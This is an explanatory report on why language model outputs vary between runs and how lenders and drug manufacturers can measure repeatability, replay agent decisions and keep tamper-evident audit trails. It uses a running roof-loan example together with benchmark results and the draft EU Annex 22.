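Rounding makes the order of additions matter, but it does not explain why the order changes. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputed the common explanation for language models, which is that a graphics chip (GPU) adds numbers on many cores at once and the cores finish in an unpredictable order. A GPU that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gives the same result to the last bit. A whole server also gives the same results if it receives exactly the same set of requests, which no customer can arrange.

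Servers process requests in groups, called *batches*, to make better use of the chips. For example, one request may require the model to add 100 numbers. On a busy server, each core has its own request and adds all 100 numbers. On a quiet server, some cores would stand idle, so the program may split the sum into five parts of 20, give each part to a different core and then add the five subtotals. This changes how the result is rounded. A system has *batch invariance* if a request's output does not depend on the other requests in its batch. Nearly all commercial services lacked this property when Thinking Machines Lab wrote about it. The lender's rating could therefore depend on how busy the provider was at the time, even though no information passes between customers.

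To measure the effect, the company's engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the answers differed only in wording at that point.

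The engineers then rewrote the *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, to add in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, was the hardest to fix because the server may also split a long prompt into pieces. Their attention kernel always uses pieces of the same size, except for any remainder. For example, it splits 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might use four pieces of 250 or another division that suits the load. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

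The deterministic software was slower. The company measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The improved version therefore took about 60% longer than the standard software, but the engineers had made little effort to optimise it, and the slowdown may be different on the 235-billion-weight model. Other developers adopted the kernels within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the kernels became part of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models.

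Whoever runs the server can therefore stop batching from changing the outputs. The roof lender can't install kernels on the provider's machines, so it can only ask whether the provider offers deterministic service, and at what price.

### Other chips and number formats

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results on one setup, but a different GPU or a new software version may still change them. Yuan and colleagues tested how much such changes matter by having four models of 7 or 8 billion weights solve mathematics and programming problems under greedy decoding. They ran each model on 12 setups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

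The least stable model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. On AIME'24, a competition mathematics test, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. The "up to 9% variation" in the paper's abstract is this standard deviation. The gap between the best and worst setups was larger, and must have been at least 17 points for 12 values with that standard deviation. The length of the model's answers had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

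AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers shift the score a lot. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the same model's score was about one point. An average over many cases can be stable while individual answers still change, so a stable average does not show that a lender can reproduce one particular refusal.

Computing in FP32 removed nearly all the variation. The standard deviation on AIME'24 fell to zero, and on the other two test sets with detailed results it stayed below 0.4 points for every model. FP32 needs more memory and computing time, so Yuan and colleagues also built a version that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 for the calculations. Whoever runs the model also decides whether to use either method.

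### A prompt that is not quite the same

Some variation arises before the model starts. The roof lender might keep a long credit policy in a database and have software insert the most relevant passages into each prompt, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. If two passages are equally relevant, the database may return them in either order, so the prompt can change even though nobody at the lender has changed anything.

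*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports that greedy decoding alone did not make early runs repeatable, partly for this reason. To address this, the software sorts passages by relevance, breaks ties by the importance of the section they come from, and breaks any remaining ties by identification number. A lender that runs its own search can do the same with almost no extra work, and it can also save the finished prompt.

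Changes on the provider's side are harder to detect. The lender can request a *model snapshot*, a fixed, named version of a model, for as long as the provider offers it. But Drapeau (2026) notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that a provider can also change its hidden instructions, its safety filters and the infrastructure around a model. Some changes are faults. Khatchadourian and Franco mention that in September 2025 Anthropic traced random anomalies in its Claude models to a wrongly compiled sampling program that failed only at certain batch sizes. A customer who tested the service when traffic was low might never have seen the fault.

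### Whether smaller models are more repeatable

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, tested five models at two temperature settings on three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three American banks, writing short client messages in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each of the 30 combinations of model, temperature and task 16 times, for a total of 480 runs, and counted outputs as identical only if every character matched.

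At temperature zero, the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's own Granite-3-8B, gave identical outputs in every run. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave identical outputs in two of 16 runs (12.5%) on each task. On the annual reports, Llama-3.3-70B gave identical outputs in 75% of runs and Mistral-Medium-2505 in 56%. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that nondeterminism comes with large models, and recommended models of 7 to 8 billion weights for all regulated tasks.

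The data can't support that conclusion, because the models differed in more than size. Qwen2.5-7B ran on a local machine through Ollama, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service, watsonx.ai. The models also come from five developers and differ in design and training. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, and its long working gives rounding errors more chances to change a word. With only one model of each kind, nobody can tell which of these differences produced the result. Size also doesn't fit the pattern very well, since Llama-3.3-70B scored 100% on both the client messages and the database queries.

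The Feynman experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the kernels, and a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B went from 80 different answers to one. Large models may still be less repeatable on ordinary servers. Testing this would require running several sizes of one model family on the same machines, with the same number format and load.

The perfect scores also call for caution, because 16 identical outputs out of 16 are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%, according to the paper's confidence interval. A bank that took the advice would also give up whatever the larger model does better, and Khatchadourian and Franco say that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

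The financial guidance they quote asks for consistent and traceable decisions, clear accountability and proper documentation. This is less strict than the proof of identical outputs that they say regulators demand. The only rule that would require identical outputs is still a draft, and it is for drug factories.

### The draft rule for drug factories

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of standards that factories must meet when they make medicines. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on adding an annex on AI. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers only models that do not learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. It states that language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.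 A factory could use a language model for other work, with qualified staff responsible for checking that its outputs are suitable.

The draft gives no reasons for this exclusion, but its other requirements suggest an argument:

1. A manufacturer may use a model for a critical task only after tests have shown that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces.
2. Test results justify later use only if the model in use behaves like the model in the tests.
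3. A model that can give different outputs for identical inputs may behave differently in use.
4. Language models can give different outputs for identical inputs.
5. Tests therefore cannot justify using a language model for a critical task.

Drapeau, writing for the drug industry, accepts something close to the second premise. He treats validation as a claim about continuity, in which past test evidence still applies to a later system because that system is sufficiently connected to the one that passed the test.

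The third premise is the weak one. Suppose two models inspect photographs of vials and each misjudges 2% of the test set, but only one always gives the same answer for the same photograph. The next vial on the line is not in the test set, so for either model the manufacturer can only infer an error rate of about 2%, and only if the new vials resemble those tested. PIC/S relies on this kind of inference in its own draft when it asks for error rates and for test sets large enough to give statistical confidence. Drapeau adds that drug makers already validate tests on living cells, whose results naturally vary, and employ people, who are even less consistent.

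When the same input always produces the same output, an investigator can rerun the case behind a wrongly released factory batch and see the error recur. An engineer can also tell from a single changed answer on an old test case that something in the system has changed. If the model samples, its answers can vary even when the system hasn't changed, so an engineer may need hundreds of runs to detect a small shift.

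A model's results can be repeatable and still be wrong, however. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where those words did not occur, it rated every deviation medium or low, although some were high-risk. Each rating looked plausible to the staff who approved it, and the error emerged only when someone compared several months of results by site. Running the cases again would presumably have produced the same wrong ratings.

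The draft partly addresses this by requiring test data for every relevant subgroup, such as each factory site, and regular checks that incoming data still resemble what the model was tested on. It evidently treats determinism as necessary but not sufficient. Bhandari's case is consistent with that view and shows that the identical-outputs clause would provide little protection on its own.

The fourth premise is not true of all language models. One with frozen weights, greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels gives identical outputs for identical inputs as long as nobody changes the hardware or software. It would meet the draft's definition of a deterministic model, yet the draft's next paragraph excludes language models by name. If nondeterminism is the reason for the exclusion, these systems should be exempt from it. In practice, the exemption would mostly help manufacturers that run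 the model in-house or whose provider guarantees the setup. It would also provide less assurance than it seems to, because a model that gives identical outputs for identical inputs can still give different outputs for similar ones. For example, adding a comma to a report may change the answer where two tokens are almost equally likely.

Deterministic decoding can also hide a model's uncertainty. In the roof-loan example, greedy decoding would give "medium" in all 1,000 runs, and a reader of those records would not know that the model gave "high" a probability of 37%. Repeated sampling would have revealed this. The draft proposes logging a confidence score with each test result and considering having the model answer "undecided" when the score is very low. Drapeau doubts that this works for language models, because the probability of a token is not the probability that a statement is true.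 He is right about confident errors, which neither repeated runs nor logged probabilities would expose. But a reviewer who saw probabilities of 55% for "medium" and 37% for "high" would at least know that the case was close, and that information is lost when only the winning answer is recorded.

Two of Drapeau's other points support the exclusion better than nondeterminism does, because they would apply even if the model always gave the same answer to the same input. The draft requires proof that no test case was part of the training data, and a manufacturer can't give that proof for a model that another company trained on a vast collection of text. The draft also requires control over every change to the model, but a customer of a hosted service may not even be able to see those changes.

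The revised text may not keep the exclusion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is writing the text, received about 1,300 comments on the draft. In February, industry associations asked for a way to use language models even in critical applications, under a strict risk-based framework (EMA meeting summary, 2026). The agency then held a workshop where experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed it in a closed session on 1 July.

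In questions published in *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA first asked the experts how the annex could accommodate models whose outputs vary. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough, and how a manufacturer can track changes when the model runs in another company's cloud. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that regulators are reconsidering the exclusion, though he says this is his own reading, not EMA's stated position.

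Annex 22 still has no final text. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending one to the European Commission, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June put publication in early 2027. The annex was a consultation draft when Bhandari's column appeared on 4 November, so a drug maker that chose a system that month had only the July 2025 wording to follow.

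## What a repeated decision does and does not show

A lender that rents its model can rarely promise a supervisor that the model will produce the same text twice. It may not have to, because the supervisor mainly wants to know whether the lender would refuse the roof loan again, and a summary in slightly different words doesn't change that. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks and defined separate agreement rates for the raw text and for the answer that software extracted from it.

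The steps before the decision can differ too. In the roof-loan example, the model only reads a prompt and writes a reply, so there are no steps to compare. Many newer systems are *agents*, in which the model chooses *tools* to use, such as a database search, and reads the results, repeating this until it can answer. Suppose the lender builds an agent that can query a credit register, look up earlier loans and hand the case to a colleague. Two runs could both end in "refuse" even though only one queried the register.

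### From the same text to the same steps

| Level | Two runs agree if | What can still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | The final answers match character for character | Everything the agent did before it wrote the answer |
| Decision | Both refuse or both approve | The wording, the reasons and the steps |
| Set of tools | Both used the same tools | The order, and how often the agent used each tool |
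| Ordered steps | Both used the same tools in the same order, equally often | What the agent searched for |
| Steps with inputs | They also sent the same inputs | What the tools returned |
| Steps with inputs and results | They also received the same results | Anything the log leaves out |

Each level from "set of tools" downwards adds detail to the one above. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that runs that agree at one level therefore also agree at every less detailed one. For example, two runs that made the same calls with the same inputs still match when the inputs are ignored. Runs that match at a less detailed level may still differ at a more detailed one, so an agreement score can only fall or stay the same as the comparison includes more detail.

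The decision is not part of this ordering, because the names of the tools do not determine what the agent concludes. Khatchadourian compared 2,957 runs of older models on invented compliance alerts and data errors. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases but took the same steps in the same order in only 26%. On the compliance alerts, GPT-OSS-20B took the same steps in all eight runs for 92% of cases but gave the same decision in 86%.

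Some of this agreement may come from the software around the model. When the program could not find a valid decision in the model's text, it filled in the last option on the list, which for data errors was "quarantine", without logging that it had done so. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study that reuses some of these records, describes a case where Qwen 2.5 7B took the same five steps in all eight runs. The last step was to apply a fix, yet the recorded decision was "quarantine" in seven runs and "auto-fix" in one. It makes little sense to quarantine a record after repairing it, so the seven "quarantine" decisions may well be defaults and "auto-fix" the model's real decision, but the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. Claude Sonnet 4's 84% may also partly reflect defaults, because "quarantine" was its most common decision in 49 of the 50 cases.

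### Scoring three runs

*Decision agreement* is the share of repeated runs that give the most common final decision. *Path agreement* is the share that follow the most common sequence of recorded steps, or path. For $N$ runs of one case, with $d_r$ for the decision and $t_r$ for the path of run $r$,

$$\text{decision agreement} = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[d_r = y], \qquad \text{path agreement} = \max_t \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[t_r = t]$$

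where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *DFAH-Bench* works through a data error, DQ-030, that an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash handled three times:

| Run | Recorded steps | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Earlier fixes, reference data, hand-over to a human | Escalate |
| 2 | Reference data, earlier fixes | Escalate |
| 3 | Earlier fixes, reference data | Escalate |

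All three decisions match, so decision agreement is 1. Each path occurs once, so path agreement is 1/3, the lowest possible score for three runs. Runs 2 and 3 made the same two searches in opposite order, which probably changed nothing. Only run 1 used the tool that hands the case to a person, while the other two ended in "escalate" without any recorded hand-over. This difference would matter a great deal if a bank's policy required a person to see such cases, but it is weighted the same in path agreement as the swapped searches.

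The two scores also have different chance baselines. An agent that picked at random among three decisions would average 63% decision agreement over three runs, because two of the three usually match by luck. Random paths would score close to 33%, because there are many more possible paths than decisions. Part of any gap between the scores therefore comes from this difference in the number of possible outcomes.

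### The DFAH-Bench results

On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian tested two agents, one built on GPT-5.6 Terra and the other on Claude Sonnet 5. Each agent handled the same 50 compliance alerts and 50 data errors three times. For each compliance alert, the agent could check sanctions lists, customer profiles and risk scores before dismissing, investigating or escalating it. This time the software rejected unreadable answers instead of filling in a default. Ten of the 600 runs lacked a valid record, and he dropped every case with such a run. That left 570 runs of 190 cases, counting each case separately for each model. One of the four combinations of model and task kept 44 cases, one fewer than the planned minimum.

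| Average agreement over three runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Ordered steps | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Steps with inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In about two-thirds of the cases where all three decisions matched, the full path still varied. Comparing the tools' results as well as their inputs made no difference here, because the simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request. A real credit register changes from week to week, so for a lender, comparing results would probably lower the score further.

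Case DQ-003 shows what the bottom row measures. Claude Sonnet 5 had to deal with a missing identifier for a security. In all three runs it fetched the details of the error, consulted reference data, searched for earlier fixes, handed the case to a human and decided "escalate". In two runs the search found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases, all resolved by escalation. In the third, the model worded the search differently and found nothing. So if the bank told an auditor that it had followed established practice, that would be true of two of the three runs.

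The same case also shows how strict the score is. The agent wrote a slightly different reason into the hand-over request each time, which alone makes all three paths different. Path agreement would have been 1/3 even if every search had found the same history.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that changes in the inputs agents gave to their tools were mostly harmless. Six models ran 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. On consistency measures that give credit for partial matches, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the inputs 0.69, while fewer than 5% of final texts were identical. Agents were correct in 90.2% of runs on tasks where the order of tools was stable, and in 61.2% where it was less stable. Variation in the inputs had no significant link to correctness, presumably because "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact.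 A lender can't assume that its own agent's variation is equally harmless, because missing a precedent is more serious than changing a capital letter.

The lender can also fix the steps in advance, which leaves the model little room to vary them. In a separate part of *DFAH-Bench*, two small models on local machines compared internal and external records in a workflow that always required the same four checks. In each of the 99 usable cases, all eight runs gave the same decision, text and full path. The models and tasks differed from those in the main experiment, so the fixed workflow may not be the only cause of this consistency.

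### How many runs it takes

Many studies report *unanimity*, the share of cases in which every run agreed. This figure depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose a model gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The probability that $k$ independent runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. The model is the same in both tests, but the longer one gives it more chances to differ. Decision agreement is much less sensitive, and would average about 91% over three runs and 90% over eight. The unanimity figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B above are therefore not comparable, because the first rests on three runs per case and the second on eight.

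A small number of runs can also make a weak decision look reliable. With the made-up probabilities for the roof loan (7.5% low, 55.4% medium, 37.1% high), three runs all agree 22% of the time. About 5% of the time all three say "high", and a supervisor who saw that would take the refusal as confirmed, although "medium" is the more likely rating. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, derives a general bound on how far the observed share of a rating can be from its true share. At 95% confidence the margin is 78 percentage points for three runs, too wide to be useful, and still 30 points for 20 runs. A calculation specific to this case gives a slightly tighter bound, but three matching runs out of three still only show that the true share is probably above 37%.

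More runs would help the applicant as well as the supervisor, because they could show that her refusal depended on chance. The original decision is a single run, and if it was atypical, later runs cannot show otherwise.

### Running the case again or replaying the record

Repeating a decision can mean several things. In a *live rerun*, the agent queries the credit register and the loan database as they are today. In a *controlled replay*, it receives the results they returned for the original decision. The lender can also reuse the model's recorded answers and rerun only the software around it.

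| Test | What runs again | What comes from the record | What it tells a supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live rerun | The model and its tools | The application | Whether the lender would decide the same way today |
| Controlled replay | The model | The application and the tools' answers | Whether the model reaches the same decision on the evidence it had |
| Replay of the whole record | The lender's own software | The application, the tools' answers and the model's answers | Whether the lender's rules turn the recorded rating into the recorded decision |

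If the applicant has paid off a credit card since the refusal, the agent may approve the loan in a live rerun. That is useful to her, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. If the agent refuses again, it may have found new grounds. To judge the original decision, the supervisor needs the controlled replay, which is possible only if the model snapshot is still available.

In a controlled replay, however, the agent may make a request it did not make the first time, as in DQ-003, and the record will hold no response to it. The lender can then let the agent search a copy of the database as it stood on the day of the original run, if it kept one, or stop the replay and report the mismatch. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) takes the second approach in an open-source recorder of agent runs, which treats any divergence in this kind of replay as a failure. If a lender's agent varied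 its requests as much as those in *DFAH-Bench*, this approach would stop many replays before they reached a decision. If the agent's tools change data, the lender also has to undo those changes between runs.

Replaying the whole record always reproduces the result because the model's answers come from storage. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replayed six recorded failures 20 times each and got identical results without calling a model. Because the answers were stored, and had been simulated in the first place, the repetition does not show what a model would do.

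Replay is a good way to test the surrounding software, however. In one of the six failures, an agent had read a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when the request was for about $1,000. Chawla and Koul ran a corrected version of the trading tool on the model's recorded, mistaken order and confirmed that the tool blocked the sale. The roof lender could likewise feed the recorded "high" into its points table and check that the score is still 540. The replay fails if the software calls a stored step more or fewer times than the record shows, but it does not detect a change in the order of the calls.

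### Whether repetition means reliability

There is some evidence that a decision is more likely to be right if an agent makes it every time. Mehta had four models answer 200 questions that required combining facts from several passages. When three runs agreed, three of the models were right 87–88% of the time, 6 to 14 points above their average for a single run. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 73% of the time when its runs agreed, compared with 72% for a single run. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models twelve times, with small changes to the request, whether a contract supported a given statement. When all twelve answers matched, GPT-5.6 Terra was right in 88.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 92.1%, compared with 80.0% and 84.7% over all their answers.

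So agreement is evidence of correctness, but about one unanimous answer in ten was still wrong in these tests. A majority vote can't correct these errors, because every run makes them. They may also become a larger share of all errors as models become more consistent. In Mehta's experiment, the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 61% of its errors on questions where it hardly varied its steps, compared with 25% for the least consistent, Llama 3.1 70B. In one example from *DFAH-Bench*, the small model Granite 4.1 3B compared two account records that differed by 2,000 cents. The rule required escalation for differences of 1,000 cents or more, but the model answered "investigate" in all three runs.

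*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found consistent but wrong answers in 5.24% of 23,170 observations, and in most of these cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every reworded version of the question. The 5.24% is a share of all answers, right and wrong, so it is not comparable with the one-in-ten figure above.

A more consistent system can be less accurate. Two of these studies tested Jev, a commercial service that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In Zhang and colleagues' study of contracts, Jev gave twelve identical answers more often than any of the three language models, but those answers were right less often (79.8%). In *DFAH-Bench*, Jev judged whether a banking agent had enough evidence for a proposed action. It repeated its verdicts more often than DeepSeek v4.1 Flash did (98.7% against 93.1%), but matched the written rules less often (54.5%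 against 82.6%). Some of its errors confused "block" with "review", which both stop the action, but it also approved a third of the requests that lacked required evidence.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share $p$ of its runs, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that fails all five of its runs scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds in four of five scores 0.36. Scores were low across 15 models released up to mid-2026, even with the temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

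Disagreement between runs may be more useful to a lender than agreement. In Mehta's data, when a model took four or more different paths in ten runs on a question, 41–65% of its answers were correct, compared with 82–87% when it took one or two. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both errors and more varied paths, and for Claude the link disappeared once Mehta allowed for difficulty. This hardly matters when choosing which files a loan officer should read closely, because hard cases are the ones that need attention.

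It is less clear what a changed path means when the decision stays the same. Khatchadourian wrote the *DFAH-Bench* cases himself, and no independent expert has judged which decisions were correct or which differences mattered. His older records contain 122 cases where the decisions were unanimous but the steps varied. In 17 of them only the order changed, and in 58 the agent used the same tools a different number of times, so many of these differences may be harmless. In the other 47 the set of tools changed, and 36 of those changes involved a check or an action, not just a source of information. A perfect score doesn't show that the log is complete, because a log that omits the same call every time would also score perfectly.

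American bank supervisors have not told lenders what level of agreement to aim for. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other agencies replaced their guidance on model risk with *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to American Banker, the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

A lender can still decide before the first run which differences between runs matter. For the roof loan, it could require that every run query the credit register under the applicant's own identification number, and that every "escalate" be followed by an actual hand-over. It could ignore the order of independent searches and the wording of free-text fields. Khatchadourian suggests that reviewers sort changed paths into harmless variation, possible control failures and unresolved cases, but he has not tested whether they can do this consistently or what it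 would cost. Full paths varied in two-thirds of the unanimous cases, so a lender that sent every difference to a reviewer would end up reviewing most of its files.

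## What an audit trail must contain and how it is protected

A supervisor can reproduce the decision to refuse the roof loan only if the lender recorded it properly at the time. Two years later, nobody can recover a temperature setting that the software never saved, or find out what the credit register contained on the morning of the decision if that wasn't recorded either.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an *audit trail* as a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical events, such as a change of model, with the decisions of the people responsible. A tamper-evident record lets an inspector detect later changes but may not prevent them. The trail for the roof loan should allow someone uninvolved in the case to reconstruct the refusal.

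Organisations keep other records that are easy to confuse with an audit trail. Software writes a *system log* to help engineers maintain it and fix faults. The log might record that a request took 3.1 seconds and ended without an error, but it rarely includes who approved the lender's instructions to the model, and an administrator can usually edit it. A *model card* is a developer's summary of what a model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. It describes the model at release and is the same for every applicant.

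An audit trail is not an explanation either. Ojewale and colleagues point out that it establishes the order of events but not what caused them. The roof lender's trail can show that the model returned "high" and that the points table then produced 540, but not which transactions in the bank statements led to "high".

### Who approved what

After an incident, investigators often have to piece together what happened in an AI system from configuration files, test results and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording the system's whole life in a single sequence of entries, from the choice of a model through testing and launch to later changes and incidents. Every entry has the same basic fields, including the time, the person or program that acted, the type of event and identifiers for the model, the data and the installation. An auditor can use the identifiers to retrieve all the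 entries for one system, in order.

Each human decision has its own entry in the same sequence. An *approval* permits something, such as putting a new version into service. A *waiver* allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a statement by a named person that something is true, for instance that a licence covers the intended use. Each entry contains the reason, scope, any conditions and references to supporting documents.

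Suppose the roof lender's credit committee approved the tool on condition that an officer reads the original statements whenever the rating is "high". In November, the head of credit suspends the condition for two weeks because of a backlog. If the officer refused the roof loan during those weeks without opening the statements, an investigator who has only the case file will blame the officer. If the audit trail records the waiver, the investigator can see that the head of credit allowed it, and can ask why. The lender's software could also check for such entries automatically and block the launch of a new version that has no approval.

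Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that this kind of recording fits into common development tools with few changes. They have not yet studied whether auditors can use the resulting records. They expect busy systems to generate millions of entries, which nobody could review without good search tools.

### The record of one refusal

The lender needs a record of each case because a history of the system is not enough to reconstruct what happened to one applicant.

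| What the lender records | In the roof-loan case | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact prompt and attachments | The instructions and statement text as sent, and the original PDFs | What information did the model have, and did the conversion to text lose any? |
| Retrieved documents | Any passages of credit policy that the software inserted, with their version and order | Which rules did the model have in front of it? |
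| Model snapshot | The version the lender requested and the version named in the response | Which model produced the rating? |
| Settings actually sent | The temperature and length limit in the outgoing request | How much could chance have affected the rating? |
| Raw output | The two-paragraph summary and "high", before any software changed them | What did the model write? |
| Parser result | The rating that the software extracted, and whether it used a default | Did the software read the answer correctly? |
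| Tool calls, with inputs and results | For an agent, the query to the credit register and the reply | What did the agent check, and what did it find? |
| Score calculation | The version of the points table, its inputs, the score of 540 and the cut-off of 580 | How did the rating become a refusal? |
| What the officer saw and changed | The screen, the documents opened, any edits and the final decision | What did the human reviewer contribute? |
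| Times and identities | The time of each step and the account of the person or program behind it | Who did what, and in what order? |
| The letter | The reasons sent to the applicant | Do these reasons match the rest of the record? |

The lender should copy the settings from the request itself, because its software may not have sent what its staff configured. Khatchadourian found that his older logs for two Claude models listed the temperature as zero, but the requests had never included a temperature, so the provider's default applied. Anyone who relied on those logs would have concluded that the models varied their decisions even at temperature zero.

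The raw output and the parser result also need separate fields. In Khatchadourian's banking tests, the Jev service returned three answers that each contained a valid choice and probabilities that added up to 0.99. The software accepted only totals within 0.0001 of 1, so it discarded the choices and recorded that the actions needed review. An auditor with only the parser result would think the call for review came from Jev, and one with only the raw output would not know why the software held the action back.

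The model snapshot is harder to verify. An organisation that runs an open-weight model can compute a fingerprint of the weights file and store it with each case. The roof lender has only the version name the model provider returns, and has to trust that the name always refers to the same weights.

To reconstruct a refusal, the lender has to store the full text of the prompt as well as its fingerprint. A fingerprint can only confirm that a copy of the prompt is genuine, and if the lender has kept no copy, nobody can recover the bank statements from it. The program by Ojewale and colleagues stores fingerprints of each request and response, with at most a short preview, and they advise organisations to prefer such metadata to raw text to protect privacy. This works well for tracking a system. A lender that also stores the full text should preferably keep it under stricter access rules than the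 trail itself, and has to reconcile keeping it with the duty to delete personal data.

Many systems keep detailed records of what the software did but record very little of what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the roof-loan case, the trail might show that the officer signed 40 seconds after opening the file and never opened the statements. It can't show what the officer was thinking, but it would rule out a claim that the officer had checked the returned payments against the original pages.

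### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a *hash*, which serves as the data's fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. A *hash chain* links the entries in a log by including the previous hash in each calculation:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

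Here $H$ is the hash function, and the first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

A toy function is enough to show how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new record and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 1, three records from the roof loan give this chain:

| Record | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score: 540 | 7 × 1 + 540 = 547 | 547 |
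| Cut-off: 580 | 7 × 547 + 580 = 4,409 | 409 |
| Officer signed at 14:52 | 7 × 409 + 1,452 = 4,315 | 315 |

After the applicant complains, an employee changes the score from 540 to 480 to make the refusal look less close. An auditor recalculates the first record's hash and gets 487, but the log has 547. The employee could replace the 547 with 487, but then the second hash would have to change from 409 to 989, and the third from 315 to 375.

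The toy function is too weak for real use because different records can easily produce the same hash. For example, a score of 1,540 would give the same first hash as 540. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function with about $10^{77}$ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

Even with SHA-256, an employee who can edit the whole log can recalculate every hash after the altered record. In the toy example, the employee would change the three hashes to 487, 989 and 375, making the chain consistent again. To make such a change detectable, the lender has to give a recent hash to someone outside its control, such as a timestamping service. If the service received 315 on the evening of the refusal, a log that now ends in 375 cannot be the original. The lender sends only the hash, which reveals nothing about the applicant.

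An outside copy is also needed to detect entries missing from the end of the log. Recalculating the chain alone isn't enough, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it lets an auditor confirm that nobody has cut the log short. If the employee deletes the record of the officer's signature, the other two records still have the correct hashes, 547 and 409. The auditor can notice the gap only by knowing how many records there should be or what the last hash was.

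If the lender lodges a hash only once each evening, an employee can still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon. Digital signatures help when several organisations contribute to a trail. If a model provider signs each response, for instance, the lender cannot change "medium" to "high" without invalidating the signature. But the lender's signature on its own entries is weak protection against tampering by the lender, which can sign the altered version.

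### What a perfect chain can leave out

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including mistakes, and cannot reveal events the software never recorded. *Capture* is the process of writing events to the audit trail, and it is complete if every relevant event is recorded.

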